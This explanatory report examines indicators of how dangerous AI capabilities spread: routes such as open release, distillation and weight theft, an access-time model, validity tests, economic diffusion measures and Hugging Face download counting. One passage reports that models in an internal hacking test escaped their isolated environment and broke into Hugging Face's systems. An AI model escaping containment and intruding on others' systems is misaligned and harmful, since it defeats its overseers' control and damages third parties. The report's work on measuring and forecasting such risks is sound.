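# Indicators of how dangerous AI capability spreads between actors

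## What does it mean for a dangerous AI capability to spread?

The diffusion of an AI capability is its spread from the actors who had it first to others. An actor can be a person, company, criminal group or state. The first actors to have a capability are usually a few frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable models at the time. When a capability could cause serious harm, governments and forecasters want to know how long others will take to get it.

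Nobody can directly observe a dangerous capability spreading. Criminal groups do not announce which models they run, and a developer that has published a model for download cannot track the copies. People who study diffusion therefore count what they can, such as downloads, modified versions of a model, research papers, and attempts to rebuild a leading system. Each count is an indicator, or proxy, and judging it requires a fairly exact idea of what it stands in for.

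### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output for any given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical paper on the release of AI models, contrasts copying a model with the spread of cheap drones through the war in Ukraine, because somebody still has to manufacture, ship, operate and maintain the drones.

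Developers choose how much access to give. Some keep a model entirely for their own use. More often they offer hosted access: the model runs on the company's computers, and customers reach it through a chat application or by sending requests from their own software. In either case the model is closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (People often say "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and the training code.)

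Diffusion depends on who keeps control of the model. The provider of a closed model can monitor use, block an account or withdraw the model, but none of this works after an open release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined user can still find a stored copy elsewhere. Users can also retrain an open-weight model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They also acknowledge that developers lose track of their models after release. Staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, helped write the framework and have no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

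### What makes a capability dangerous

Hacking is a convenient example. A model that can find an unknown flaw in software and write the code to exploit it is as useful to someone who wants to break in as it is to the company that owns the software. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had got out of their isolated environment through such a flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models.

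*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the term "dangerous capability" only for a skill that eases a constraint that was actually holding a would-be attacker back, so the danger depends on who the attacker is. In the guide's model, each actor starts with some resources, such as money, staff, expertise and equipment, and a particular harm becomes feasible once the actor has enough of them. AI can supply some of what an actor lacks, but not materials such as enriched uranium. An intelligence service that already employs skilled hackers gains mostly speed, while a novice might gain the ability itself.

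In biology, there can be a large gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Today's models are much stronger, so the null result may not hold for them, but someone with a written protocol still has to do the laboratory work to produce a virus. A new hacking ability can cause harm sooner, because the targets, the tools and the check on whether an attack worked are all on computers.

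Other definitions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes deception, political strategy, weapons development and an AI system's ability to spread itself. It also reports a concern that containment becomes infeasible once such capabilities have spread. Nobody has measured whether this judgment is correct, but it explains why people want indicators that give early warning.

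### The routes by which an actor gains a capability

Suppose a criminal group wants a model that can find exploitable flaws in banking software. The simplest way to get one is to wait for an open release and download the weights. The group could also pay for hosted access, through an intermediary if the provider screens its customers. Or it could use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of requests. American security agencies accuse six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

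A capability can also spread through theft of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though a well-executed theft would not become public. Replication means training a new model from scratch to match a known one. An actor may also develop the same capability independently, without copying anyone. Both are beyond most criminal groups but are options for a state or a large company.

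A capability can spread without the original model, because a rival's model can provide the same ability if it is good enough. Commey therefore defines access by the moment an actor can first use an "adequate substitute" for a specified capability. The capability has to be specified because a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided. The claim that "hacking ability has spread" leaves out both the task and the recipient, and whether it is true can depend on either.

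Government policy also tends to act on one route at a time. Commey notes that US chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

### From announcement to harmful use

A model reaches new users in stages, and Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and deployment by the actor of interest. The gaps between these dates vary widely. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss, respectively, on the day they announced them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Commey chose these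 five releases to show the range, so they are not evidence of what is typical.

The date that matters most for risk is when the actor of interest deploys the model, and this date is usually not published. By then the actor has effective access, which means it can use an adequate model for a given task and has the necessary hardware, skill and tools. The tools include a harness, which is software around the model that gives it memory, a plan of work and the means to act on other computers. Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it requires a cluster of processors that few organisations own. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

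Hosted access can also fall short of effective access, as it did when Hugging Face's staff analysed the July break-in. They wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and first tried commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Commey warns that nobody can tell from a single incident how often this happens.

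A hacker with a working model must still choose a target, break in, maintain access, and avoid detection before causing harm, and some who could do all this never try. Defenders also face a delay, since a model may write a good patch for a flaw in minutes, but the patch protects nobody until people have tested and installed it.

### How the routes combine

An actor needs only one route to succeed. Commey writes this as a minimum: if *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the times at which three routes would each deliver an adequate substitute, the actor's access time is

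*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃).

To get probabilities out of this, the model treats each route as having a constant rate, λ, of opening per year. The chance that a route is still shut after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them are still shut is the product of the separate chances, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*) × e^(−λ₃*t*) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂+λ₃)*t*).

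So the rates add. Here is the criminal group again, with invented numbers:

| Route | Rate per year | Chance of access within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.3 | 26% |
| Hosted access through an intermediary | 0.4 | 33% |
| Theft or leak | 0.2 | 18% |
| Any of the three | 0.9 | 59% |

An analyst whose indicator covers only open releases would put the chance at 26%, less than half the true figure. The error in waiting time is larger. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so it is about 1.1 years for the three routes together and 3.3 years for open release alone.

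The indicator also misleads about the effects of policy. If governments stopped every open release of such models, the indicator would drop from 26% to zero, as though diffusion had ended. But the group's chance of access within the year would only fall from 59% to 45%.

Commey built the model to compare attackers with defenders. If attackers find substitutes for a withheld AI system faster than defenders do, withholding it leaves attackers with an advantage in access. The paper's baseline uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey lists the real time that sophisticated actors need among the quantities nobody has measured.

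The arithmetic relies on two convenient assumptions that are often false. The first is that rates are constant, which implies that a group that has waited a year without success is no closer to it than on its first day. In practice, the rate for open release stays near zero for months, then jumps on the day someone publishes suitable weights. Falling prices and better tools raise rates more gradually.

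The routes are not independent if one event can open several of them, or if actors learn from each other. For example, weights stolen in a breach at a frontier laboratory might appear on a public file-sharing site a week later. With the three one-year chances in the table unchanged, the combined chance is only 33% if the routes overlap as much as possible, so that the most likely one opens whenever a less likely one does. It is 77% if no two routes ever open in the same year, and 59% if they are independent. Adding up rates from separate indicators without knowing how the routes are linked can therefore give an estimate that is much too high or much too low.

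If a route requires weights, processors and a skilled operator, the actor gets effective access only when the last of them arrives, so the time for that route is the maximum of the three times rather than the minimum. Where one task can start only after another ends, the durations add up. Commey acknowledges that neither pattern generally fits the constant-rate formula, and that partial substitutes, which work for only some of the task, would need a more complicated model. In all these cases, the time to access is still the minimum over routes, but it can no longer be calculated by simply adding the routes' rates.

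### Four tests for an indicator

Social scientists have long had the same trouble with other things they can't observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence. They use the term validity for the degree to which an indicator measures what people take it to measure. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels, from top to bottom: the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it; the systematized concept, which is the explicit definition a researcher adopts; the indicator; and the scores it gives for particular cases. A measurement is valid when the scores can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the definition.

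In research on democracy, mistakes often occur when scholars choose an indicator to match a definition. Several scholars defined democracy to include universal suffrage but then used indicators that recorded only whether men could vote. Similarly, if the definition of spread covers every route to access, a count of open releases misses the other routes.

The scheme also separates disagreements about what a concept means from disagreements about how to measure it. *Position* (Wallach et al., 2025) recommends it for testing AI systems partly for that reason. One analyst may hold that hacking ability has spread once anybody can rent it, and another that it has spread only when criminals can run it unsupervised. Better download figures will not settle that dispute, because it is about the concept. If both analysts define spread as effective access, they can usefully argue about whether downloads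 measure it. Four questions then cover most of the analysis.

An indicator should measure the specific capability of concern. A count of downloads across all open-weight models includes translation tools and image generators as well as the few models that can find exploitable software flaws. Counting only strong general models helps, but a model may improve overall without improving as much at hacking.

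Download counts don't distinguish dangerous actors from harmless ones. If ten thousand students and one ransomware gang download a model, the count is 10,001, and it would barely change without the gang. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing an attacker before anyone tests a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Most public counts record none of them. The same count can also mean different things for different models. A thousand copies of a model that runs on a laptop may well be a thousand working installations, but that is unlikely for Kimi K3.

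An indicator of spread may show only that an actor has a capability, not that the actor uses it. Economists distinguish having a technology from using it heavily, and someone with a file on disk may not be running it or have any interest in it. Evidence of attacks does show use, but it misses a state agency that has the capability and is holding it in reserve.

An indicator that moves before a capability spreads can serve as a warning, though it raises a false alarm if the spread never follows. One that moves afterward can still be used to check a forecast. Whether an indicator is early or late may depend on the route by which the capability spreads. Downloads of Kimi K3's weights could not have begun until July 27, eleven days after customers got hosted access, so a download count would have come too late to warn of their access. For an actor still waiting for hardware, the same count would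 have come early.

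## How do economists separate adoption, intensity of use and capacity to produce?

Economists have rarely been able to describe the spread of technologies such as looms, tractors and telephones with one number. A country can have a technology but use little of it, or use a lot of it without being able to make it. Adoption, also called the extensive margin, is whether an actor has a technology at all, and since when. Intensity of use, or the intensive margin, is how much adopters use it. Production capacity is the ability to make the technology oneself.

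### Presence, share and the S-shaped curve

In *Technology Diffusion*, a survey chapter in a handbook of economic growth, Comin and Mestieri (2014) start with the crudest measure, which records whether a technology is present in a country (1) or absent (0). Researchers have applied this measure to the distant past by averaging the scores over a list of technologies. For the year 1500, the average over 24 technologies is 0.87 for Europe and 0.14 for the Americas. The method separates places well when technologies take centuries to arrive, but it is less useful after about 1900 because a country with a hundred telephones gets the same score as one with a hundred million.

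A finer measure is the share of potential adopters who have the technology. If *M* is the number of potential adopters and *m*ₜ the number who have adopted by time *t*, the share is *m*ₜ/*M*. Plotted over time, it usually makes an S: a few pioneers, then a rush, then a levelling off. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic:

*L*ₜ = δ₁ / (1 + e^(−(δ₂ + δ₃*t*)))

Here δ₁ is the share's long-run ceiling, δ₃ is the speed of adoption, and δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is fastest when the share reaches half its ceiling, at *t* = −δ₂/δ₃. Such curves fit the spread of hybrid corn across US states, an antibiotic among doctors in four American cities, and 22 manufacturing processes in Britain.

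Several models can explain why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. In "epidemic" models, people adopt a technology once they hear about it from someone who already has it. Other models assume that everyone is well informed but that firms adopt at different times because their costs and benefits differ. Later adopters may also copy earlier ones. All of these produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anyone who wants to slow the spread would need to know, since keeping a technique secret does little if the main obstacle is the price of equipment.

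Two assumptions behind the share are a problem for dangerous AI capabilities. The first is that the number of potential adopters, *M*, is known. For hybrid corn, *M* is roughly the number of farms, but nobody knows how many groups would use an AI hacking tool if they could get one, so even a perfect count of those that have it would not yield a share. The second is that adopters pay once and then keep the technology for good. That holds for downloaded weights but not for hosted access, so the number of adopters can fall.

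### Counting use as well as users

A company counts as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do, so adopters can differ greatly in how much they use it. Comin and Mestieri cite a study of cotton mills around 1910 in which differences in how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms explained most of the productivity gap between countries.

Surveys of individual firms seldom record intensity, so economists often work from national totals, divided by population or by the size of the economy. Comin and his co-authors assembled a dataset of this kind covering 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. For payment cards, it records transactions per person, which is a product of two things:

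transactions per person = share of people with a card × transactions per cardholder

In a hypothetical country where 40% of people have a card and each cardholder makes 50 payments a year, the average is 20 payments per person. The average is also 20 if 80% have a card and each cardholder makes 25 payments. Separating adoption from intensity of use therefore requires knowing at least one of two other figures, the share of people with a card or the number of payments per cardholder.

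AI statistics can also be divided into adoption and intensity of use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes growth in both. The user base is becoming more global, and people use the chatbot more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. Other statistics combine the two. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers worldwide uploaded code changes 78% more often than a year earlier, and attributes the increase to better AI coding tools. That figure alone doesn't show whether more people are writing code or the same people are writing more of it.

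Kilowatt-hours can't be compared directly with numbers of computers, so economists convert intensity of use into time. A country's usage lag for a technology is the number of years since the United States last used it as intensively as that country does now. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. These lags don't measure when a technology arrived, because a country can have it for a long time and still use it less intensively, as Uruguay did with electricity.

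Usage lags are backward-looking, so Uruguay's 41-year lag doesn't predict that it would reach the American level of 1990 in 2031. The same lag can also mean a small gap or a very large one. If use in the leading country grows by 3% a year, a follower five years behind is at 86% of the leader's level. If use doubles every year, the follower is at 3%. The capability lag that AI forecasters quote for open-weight models is similar and can also mean a small or large gap, but it compares how well models perform rather than how much people use them.

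### Why extrapolating the curve is risky

The logistic curve fits shares of adopters well, but it often fits poorly when the measure includes intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri report that economists used such measures to fit a separate curve to each of 5,678 pairs of a technology and a country. They then excluded pairs with data only from the late stages of diffusion and pairs where something better had replaced the technology. Of the 3,921 pairs that remained, the curve described 2,084 (53%) poorly.

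The most common failure, with 1,098 cases, was a ceiling that kept rising, as it did for cars, televisions, personal computers and air freight. A share cannot pass 100%, but the number of computers per person has no obvious limit. In 454 cases, the fitted curve sloped downward although nothing had replaced the technology. In Tanzania, for example, the population grew faster than the number of cars. In another 202 cases, the curve put the first adoption before the technology's invention.

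Counts of model downloads or requests are more like cars per person than like the share of farmers who have adopted a technology. They have no natural ceiling, because one user can download a model repeatedly or send it a million requests. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to these counts and concludes that the spread is nearly over may be mistaking a pause for the end.

Even a true share is hard to extrapolate early on, because the first part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. The table compares two hypothetical technologies that start at 1% and have the same speed (δ₃ = 1 per year) but different ceilings.

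| Year | Share if the ceiling is 20% | Share if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 52.2% |

After one year, the difference between the two technologies would be within ordinary measurement error. By year five, one has almost stopped spreading and the other has reached half the population.

Comin and Mestieri prefer to separate adoption lag from intensity of use by comparing countries' curves over time. On a logarithmic scale, electricity output in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya follows roughly the same curve, shifted right where electricity arrived later and down where people use less of it. Comin and Mestieri therefore estimate the common shape from countries with long records (the United States, Britain and France), then use it to estimate every other country's lag and intensity. The estimates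 are plausible and precise for about two-thirds of country-technology pairs. The method is hard to apply to AI because even the leaders have only a few years of records, too little so far to estimate much of a common curve.

### Early arrival with little use

Adoption speed and intensity of use can give opposite impressions of the same technology. Steam and motor ships took 121 years on average to reach a country, the longest lag of the 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's estimates, but the average country then used them about as intensively as Western countries did. The internet took 7 years, the shortest lag, but its average intensity of use was 38% of the Western level.

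A similar split appears over time. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies invented over two centuries, in 139 countries. They found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had converged while intensity of use had diverged. The trend lines in their handbook chapter give an idea of the scale:

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
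|---|---|---|
| Typical adoption lag, Western countries | 39 years | 10 years |
| Typical adoption lag, other countries | 88 years | 14 years |
| Intensity in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 68% | 28% |

The gap in arrival between Western countries (including Japan) and the rest shrank from almost 50 years to about 4, while the gap in intensity of use more than doubled. Individual technologies deviate widely from these trend lines, particularly on intensity, where the date of invention accounts for only 13% of the variation outside the West.

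Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the two diffusion trends account for about three-quarters of this increase. Slow arrival of technologies contributed much of it in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use did in the twentieth. Counting only which countries had each technology would have suggested that the world was becoming more equal.

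This pattern is more pronounced for open-weight AI models. The model file becomes available almost everywhere on the same day, so the adoption lag can be close to zero, but publishing the file doesn't make the processors needed for heavy use any more evenly distributed.

### The capacity to produce

None of these measures shows whether a country can make what it uses. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce things that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread new technology through an economy after its invention. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that assessments of national power give too much weight to innovation. A country that innovates well but spreads new technology poorly has what he calls a diffusion deficit, and is less likely to sustain its rise than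 its capacity to innovate suggests.

Ding's historical case is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It launched the first satellite, spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country by 1970, and produced about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Many Western observers expected it to become a technological giant. Ding's short essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, cites a comparison of countries across nine fields of technology in which the Soviet Union ranked best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them throughout its economy. The CIA noted in 1969 that the average technology in use in the Soviet Union did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major industry. By the 1970s, Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

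Ding sees a similar deficit in China. The country does well on patents, scientific papers and research spending, but it ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. For AI, he counted universities able to train ordinary AI engineers and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States in 2020–21.

The university count supports the general point less well than the Soviet case, in which observers made the error at the time and later events showed that they were wrong. A university qualified if at least one of its researchers had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference, so Ding is using publications, normally a sign of innovation, as a proxy for the supply of working engineers. The count also doesn't measure how many engineers each university trains, and it predates the strong open-weight models that Chinese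 companies have released in the last two years.

Production capacity overlaps with innovation capacity, but a laboratory can train a model from a published recipe without inventing anything. For a dangerous capability, production capacity matters mainly because it makes an actor independent. An actor that can train its own model doesn't have to wait for a release, and no provider can cut off its access.

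### Microsoft's AI user share

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and diffusion, which distinguish building AI from using it. The United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks only 21st in adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

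Microsoft estimated that 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, the leader, and 17.8% worldwide. In the second quarter, the American share rose to 33.0% and the world's to 18.8%, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States stayed in 21st place. Microsoft sometimes calls such shares "intensity of use", but economists would call them adoption, because they count someone who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as someone who works with it all day.

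Nobody surveyed these people. Microsoft's researchers infer the numbers from the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company, by a method that Misra, Wang and colleagues set out in *Measuring AI Diffusion*:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × adjustment for mobile phones

To measure adoption, they look for visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They include only people with at least 90 minutes of recorded computer use in a month, because lighter users may do most of their computing elsewhere and including them would lower the figure.

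Many people refuse to share their data, particularly in parts of Europe. Where the sharing rate is below the global average, the researchers mix the country's figure with the worldwide one, in proportion to the shortfall. For example, if a country's raw figure is 40%, the world's is 20%, and the country's people share data at half the average rate, the adjusted figure is 30%. This protects against strange results from small samples, but it may also make these countries look more typical than they are.

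For the device term, Misra and colleagues rescale devices per person into an index on which the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1. To estimate phone use, they assume that AI use splits between mobile and desktop in the same way as web traffic. They then add the desktop and mobile shares and subtract the people counted twice, treating the two kinds of use as independent. If 20% of people use AI on desktops and 15% on phones, the overlap is 3% (0.20 × 0.15) and the total is 32%. They acknowledge that the real overlap is probably bigger and expect a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If everyone in this example who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true total would be 20%.

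With so many adjustments, a country's exact rank means little. In the June 2025 figures, the United States was 23rd with 26.3%, and the eleven economies from 19th to 29th place were within 1.2 percentage points of one another. The gap between the United States and the Emirates, then at 59.4%, is much harder to attribute to method. Ranking by share also doesn't show how many people are involved. A third of working-age Americans is several times the population of the Emirates.

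The user share has more basic limits as an indicator of dangerous diffusion. Microsoft has little data from Russia and Iran and incomplete data from China, three countries that Western security agencies watch closely. The method also depends on visits to AI websites, so it doesn't count a group running an open-weight model on its own server.

### From average use to dangerous actors

Averages are useful to economists because a country's income depends on what most of its firms and workers do. But the harm from a dangerous capability may depend on a few actors, who barely change an average or a download count. If a million people each send an AI service 100 requests a month, and ten criminals join and send 10,000 each, the average rises from 100 to about 100.1.

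For this purpose, the crude measure of presence or absence becomes useful again, applied to actors instead of countries. A government that fears a particular ransomware group wants to know whether that group has the capability. The intensity of that group's use also matters, because a group with enough processors to attack a thousand companies at once is a bigger threat than one that can attack only one at a time.

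A state with a diffusion deficit can still be dangerous. The Soviet Union lagged in ordinary factory technology but still put the first satellite into orbit, because a state can concentrate its best people and equipment on one project. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) explained that his argument concerns long-run economic growth, and that measures of innovation may rightly come first for questions of military power.

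The three categories are still useful for sorting AI indicators, as long as readers don't treat a national average as a measure of danger. Some indicators fit two categories, such as processors, which can run models or train them. Publications are hard to place in any category because, as Comin and Mestieri note, the number of new technology books rises after research spending and patents but before other signs of diffusion. The table shows the closest category for each indicator.

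| Indicator | Closest category | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI user share | Adoption | How many people use AI, but not how much |
| Downloads of a model | Adoption | Transfers of the file, whether or not anyone runs it |
| Capability lag of open-weight models | Adoption | When a capability becomes available, which is the earliest that most actors could adopt it |
| Requests per user | Intensity | How heavily existing users rely on a service |
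| Observed attacks that used AI | Intensity | Harmful use that somebody has detected and reported |
| Derivative models | Intensity, with some production | Work by people who have a model and the skill to modify it |
| Processors | Intensity and production | The means to run models at scale or to train new ones |
| Research papers | Production | Published knowledge about how to build or improve models |
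| Replications of a leading model | Production | Whether others can train something comparable themselves |

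## What do download counts measure?

Companies that publish open-weight models often quote their download counts. In August 2026, Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months, and Fortune (2026) compared this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. The Google and Meta figures came from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Under Hugging Face's counting rules, the number of downloads is not the number of users or copies.

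### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, called a repository. A large model's weights may fill dozens of files, so counting every file requested would record one download as dozens. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site avoids this by counting only requests for certain "query files". The default is config.json, a small text file that describes the model, though some software libraries specify a different file.

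The count rises by one each time a person or program sends the server a GET or HEAD request for a query file, such as config.json. A GET request fetches the file itself, whereas a HEAD request fetches only details such as its size. Software that already has a model on disk may send a HEAD request to check for a newer version, and this counts as a download even though no part of the model is transferred. Fetching config.json without the weights also counts.

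For datasets, Hugging Face counts all requests from one internet address within five minutes as a single download. Its rules for models don't mention combining requests this way, so a program that loads a model a hundred times a day can add a hundred downloads. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a private model had 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at its page. A staff member explained that the page's demonstration feature had loaded the model in the background, which raised the count.

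The site provides two download totals, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. The 30-day total can fall because busy days drop out of the window. In *Model download statistics*, another forum thread, a researcher collecting daily figures confused the two totals and wondered how a speech model could lose downloads overnight.

In June 2026, the all-time download totals of several Hugging Face models fell, which should never happen to a cumulative count. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total had dropped 10.4% in five days, from 6.69 million to 6.00 million, and Qwen3.5-4B's had dropped 8.6%, from 19.7 million to 18.0 million. Hugging Face staff said they were working on the issue, which they already knew about, but didn't give a cause. Anyone estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total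 from the next would have got negative numbers. Hugging Face's documentation says publishers can export daily records for their own repositories, but outsiders generally have only the public totals.

### Repeats, compressed copies and other sites

Automated systems can push a download count very high. Software teams test each change to their code, often on a fresh machine that has to download everything again. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. AI coding agents also download files directly from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. The website AI World notes that some people download a model repeatedly to raise its count.

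Compressed copies can make a model's download count too high or too low. Many people who run models on their own computers use a format called GGUF, and a GGUF repository often contains the same model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so a user who copies a folder of ten versions registers ten downloads, though the company expects most users to take only one. But these copies are usually in someone else's repository, which has its own counter, so an analyst who looks only at the model's official page misses their downloads. The AI Wire reports that Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models.

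Download counts also leave out some copies. Users in China rely on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, because Hugging Face is not accessible there (Bourdois, 2025, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*). A company can download a model once and install it on a thousand machines. A criminal group can get the weights from a file-sharing network or an acquaintance.

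### A corrected count

Several of Longpre's co-authors work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to internal records. The team analysed weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per model per day. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads.

Their total was 2.2 billion. Bourdois added up the public all-time counts on October 1, 2025, and got 45.4 billion. The totals differ slightly in dates and coverage, but hardly enough to explain a ratio of about 20 to 1. Most of the public count probably comes from users downloading the same model again on the same day.

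Even with a daily limit, a system that downloads a model every morning counts 365 times a year. For their main results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. They argue that outdated software causes much of the later traffic. In a revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they also tried having no age limit, which let old models dominate the results, and a six-month limit, which showed the same broad trends more sharply.

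Bourdois objects that the age limit favours English, because developers working in other languages use older models for longer. He expected CamemBERT, a French model published in 2019, to get about 10 million downloads in 2025, none of which would count. Similarly, a model that can find exploitable software flaws remains dangerous after its first year, but the measure excludes new downloads of it.

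The data also exclude models that were removed or made private before collection. This gap is minor for most purposes, but it could be serious for dangerous capabilities, since sites have the most reason to remove harmful models.

The main results concern concentration. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. To follow changes over time, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

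*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The concentration of downloads among developers can be scored so that a single developer with all the downloads would score 1, and ten with equal shares would score 0.1. Concentration fell steeply after the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted into their own published variants. It began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the latest year's downloads.

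Longpre and colleagues describe the fall as a diffusion of power, but the index measures how widely downloads are spread among publishers, not how many people have a capability. A thousand new art styles for an image generator would lower the index without making anybody more dangerous, and it would rise if everyone downloaded the same powerful hacking model.

### China's share of downloads

In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads on the corrected measure and American ones had 15.8%, the first time China was ahead. But in Bourdois's figures from about the same time, American publishers had 56.4% and Chinese ones 5.2% among the 50 most downloaded publishers, which account for 80% of the public all-time count. By August 2026, Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reported a Chinese share of 41%.

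Old American models explain much of the gap between the first two sets of figures. BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, accounts for 64% of Google's all-time downloads in Bourdois's data, and the one-year limit excludes it. The 41% figure comes from a later date and may be based on different counting rules, so the difference between it and 17.1% is not a reliable measure of growth.

Models published by individuals and international online groups received 57.6% of downloads on the corrected measure, far more than those from China and the United States combined. Many of these groups repackage other developers' models, and a DeepSeek model compressed by an international group counts as international rather than Chinese. All these shares refer to the publisher's country. They don't show where the people downloading the models live, which a government worried about diffusion would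 want to know.

### Do downloads track capability?

The first of the four tests for an indicator is whether it measures the capability of concern. Overall download figures fail this test badly because they mostly reflect small models that do simple jobs. Among models whose size Bourdois could determine, those with fewer than a billion parameters received 92.48% of downloads, and those with fewer than 100 million received 40%. The largest open models of 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion parameters. Encoders, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search or sort it, accounted for more than 45% of downloads, while models of the type behind chatbots accounted for 9.5%.

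Hugging Face's mid-year report for 2026 has similar figures, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Models under a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads and those over 100 billion had 1%. That 1% could still be a lot of downloads, about 450 million if applied to Bourdois's total of 45.4 billion.

Downloads are also heavily concentrated in a few models. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 1% of models had 99% of downloads, and the mid-year report found that the top 1.5% had 99.2%. Some published versions of this statistic are wrong. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, but in Longpre and colleagues' data that share belongs to the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks.

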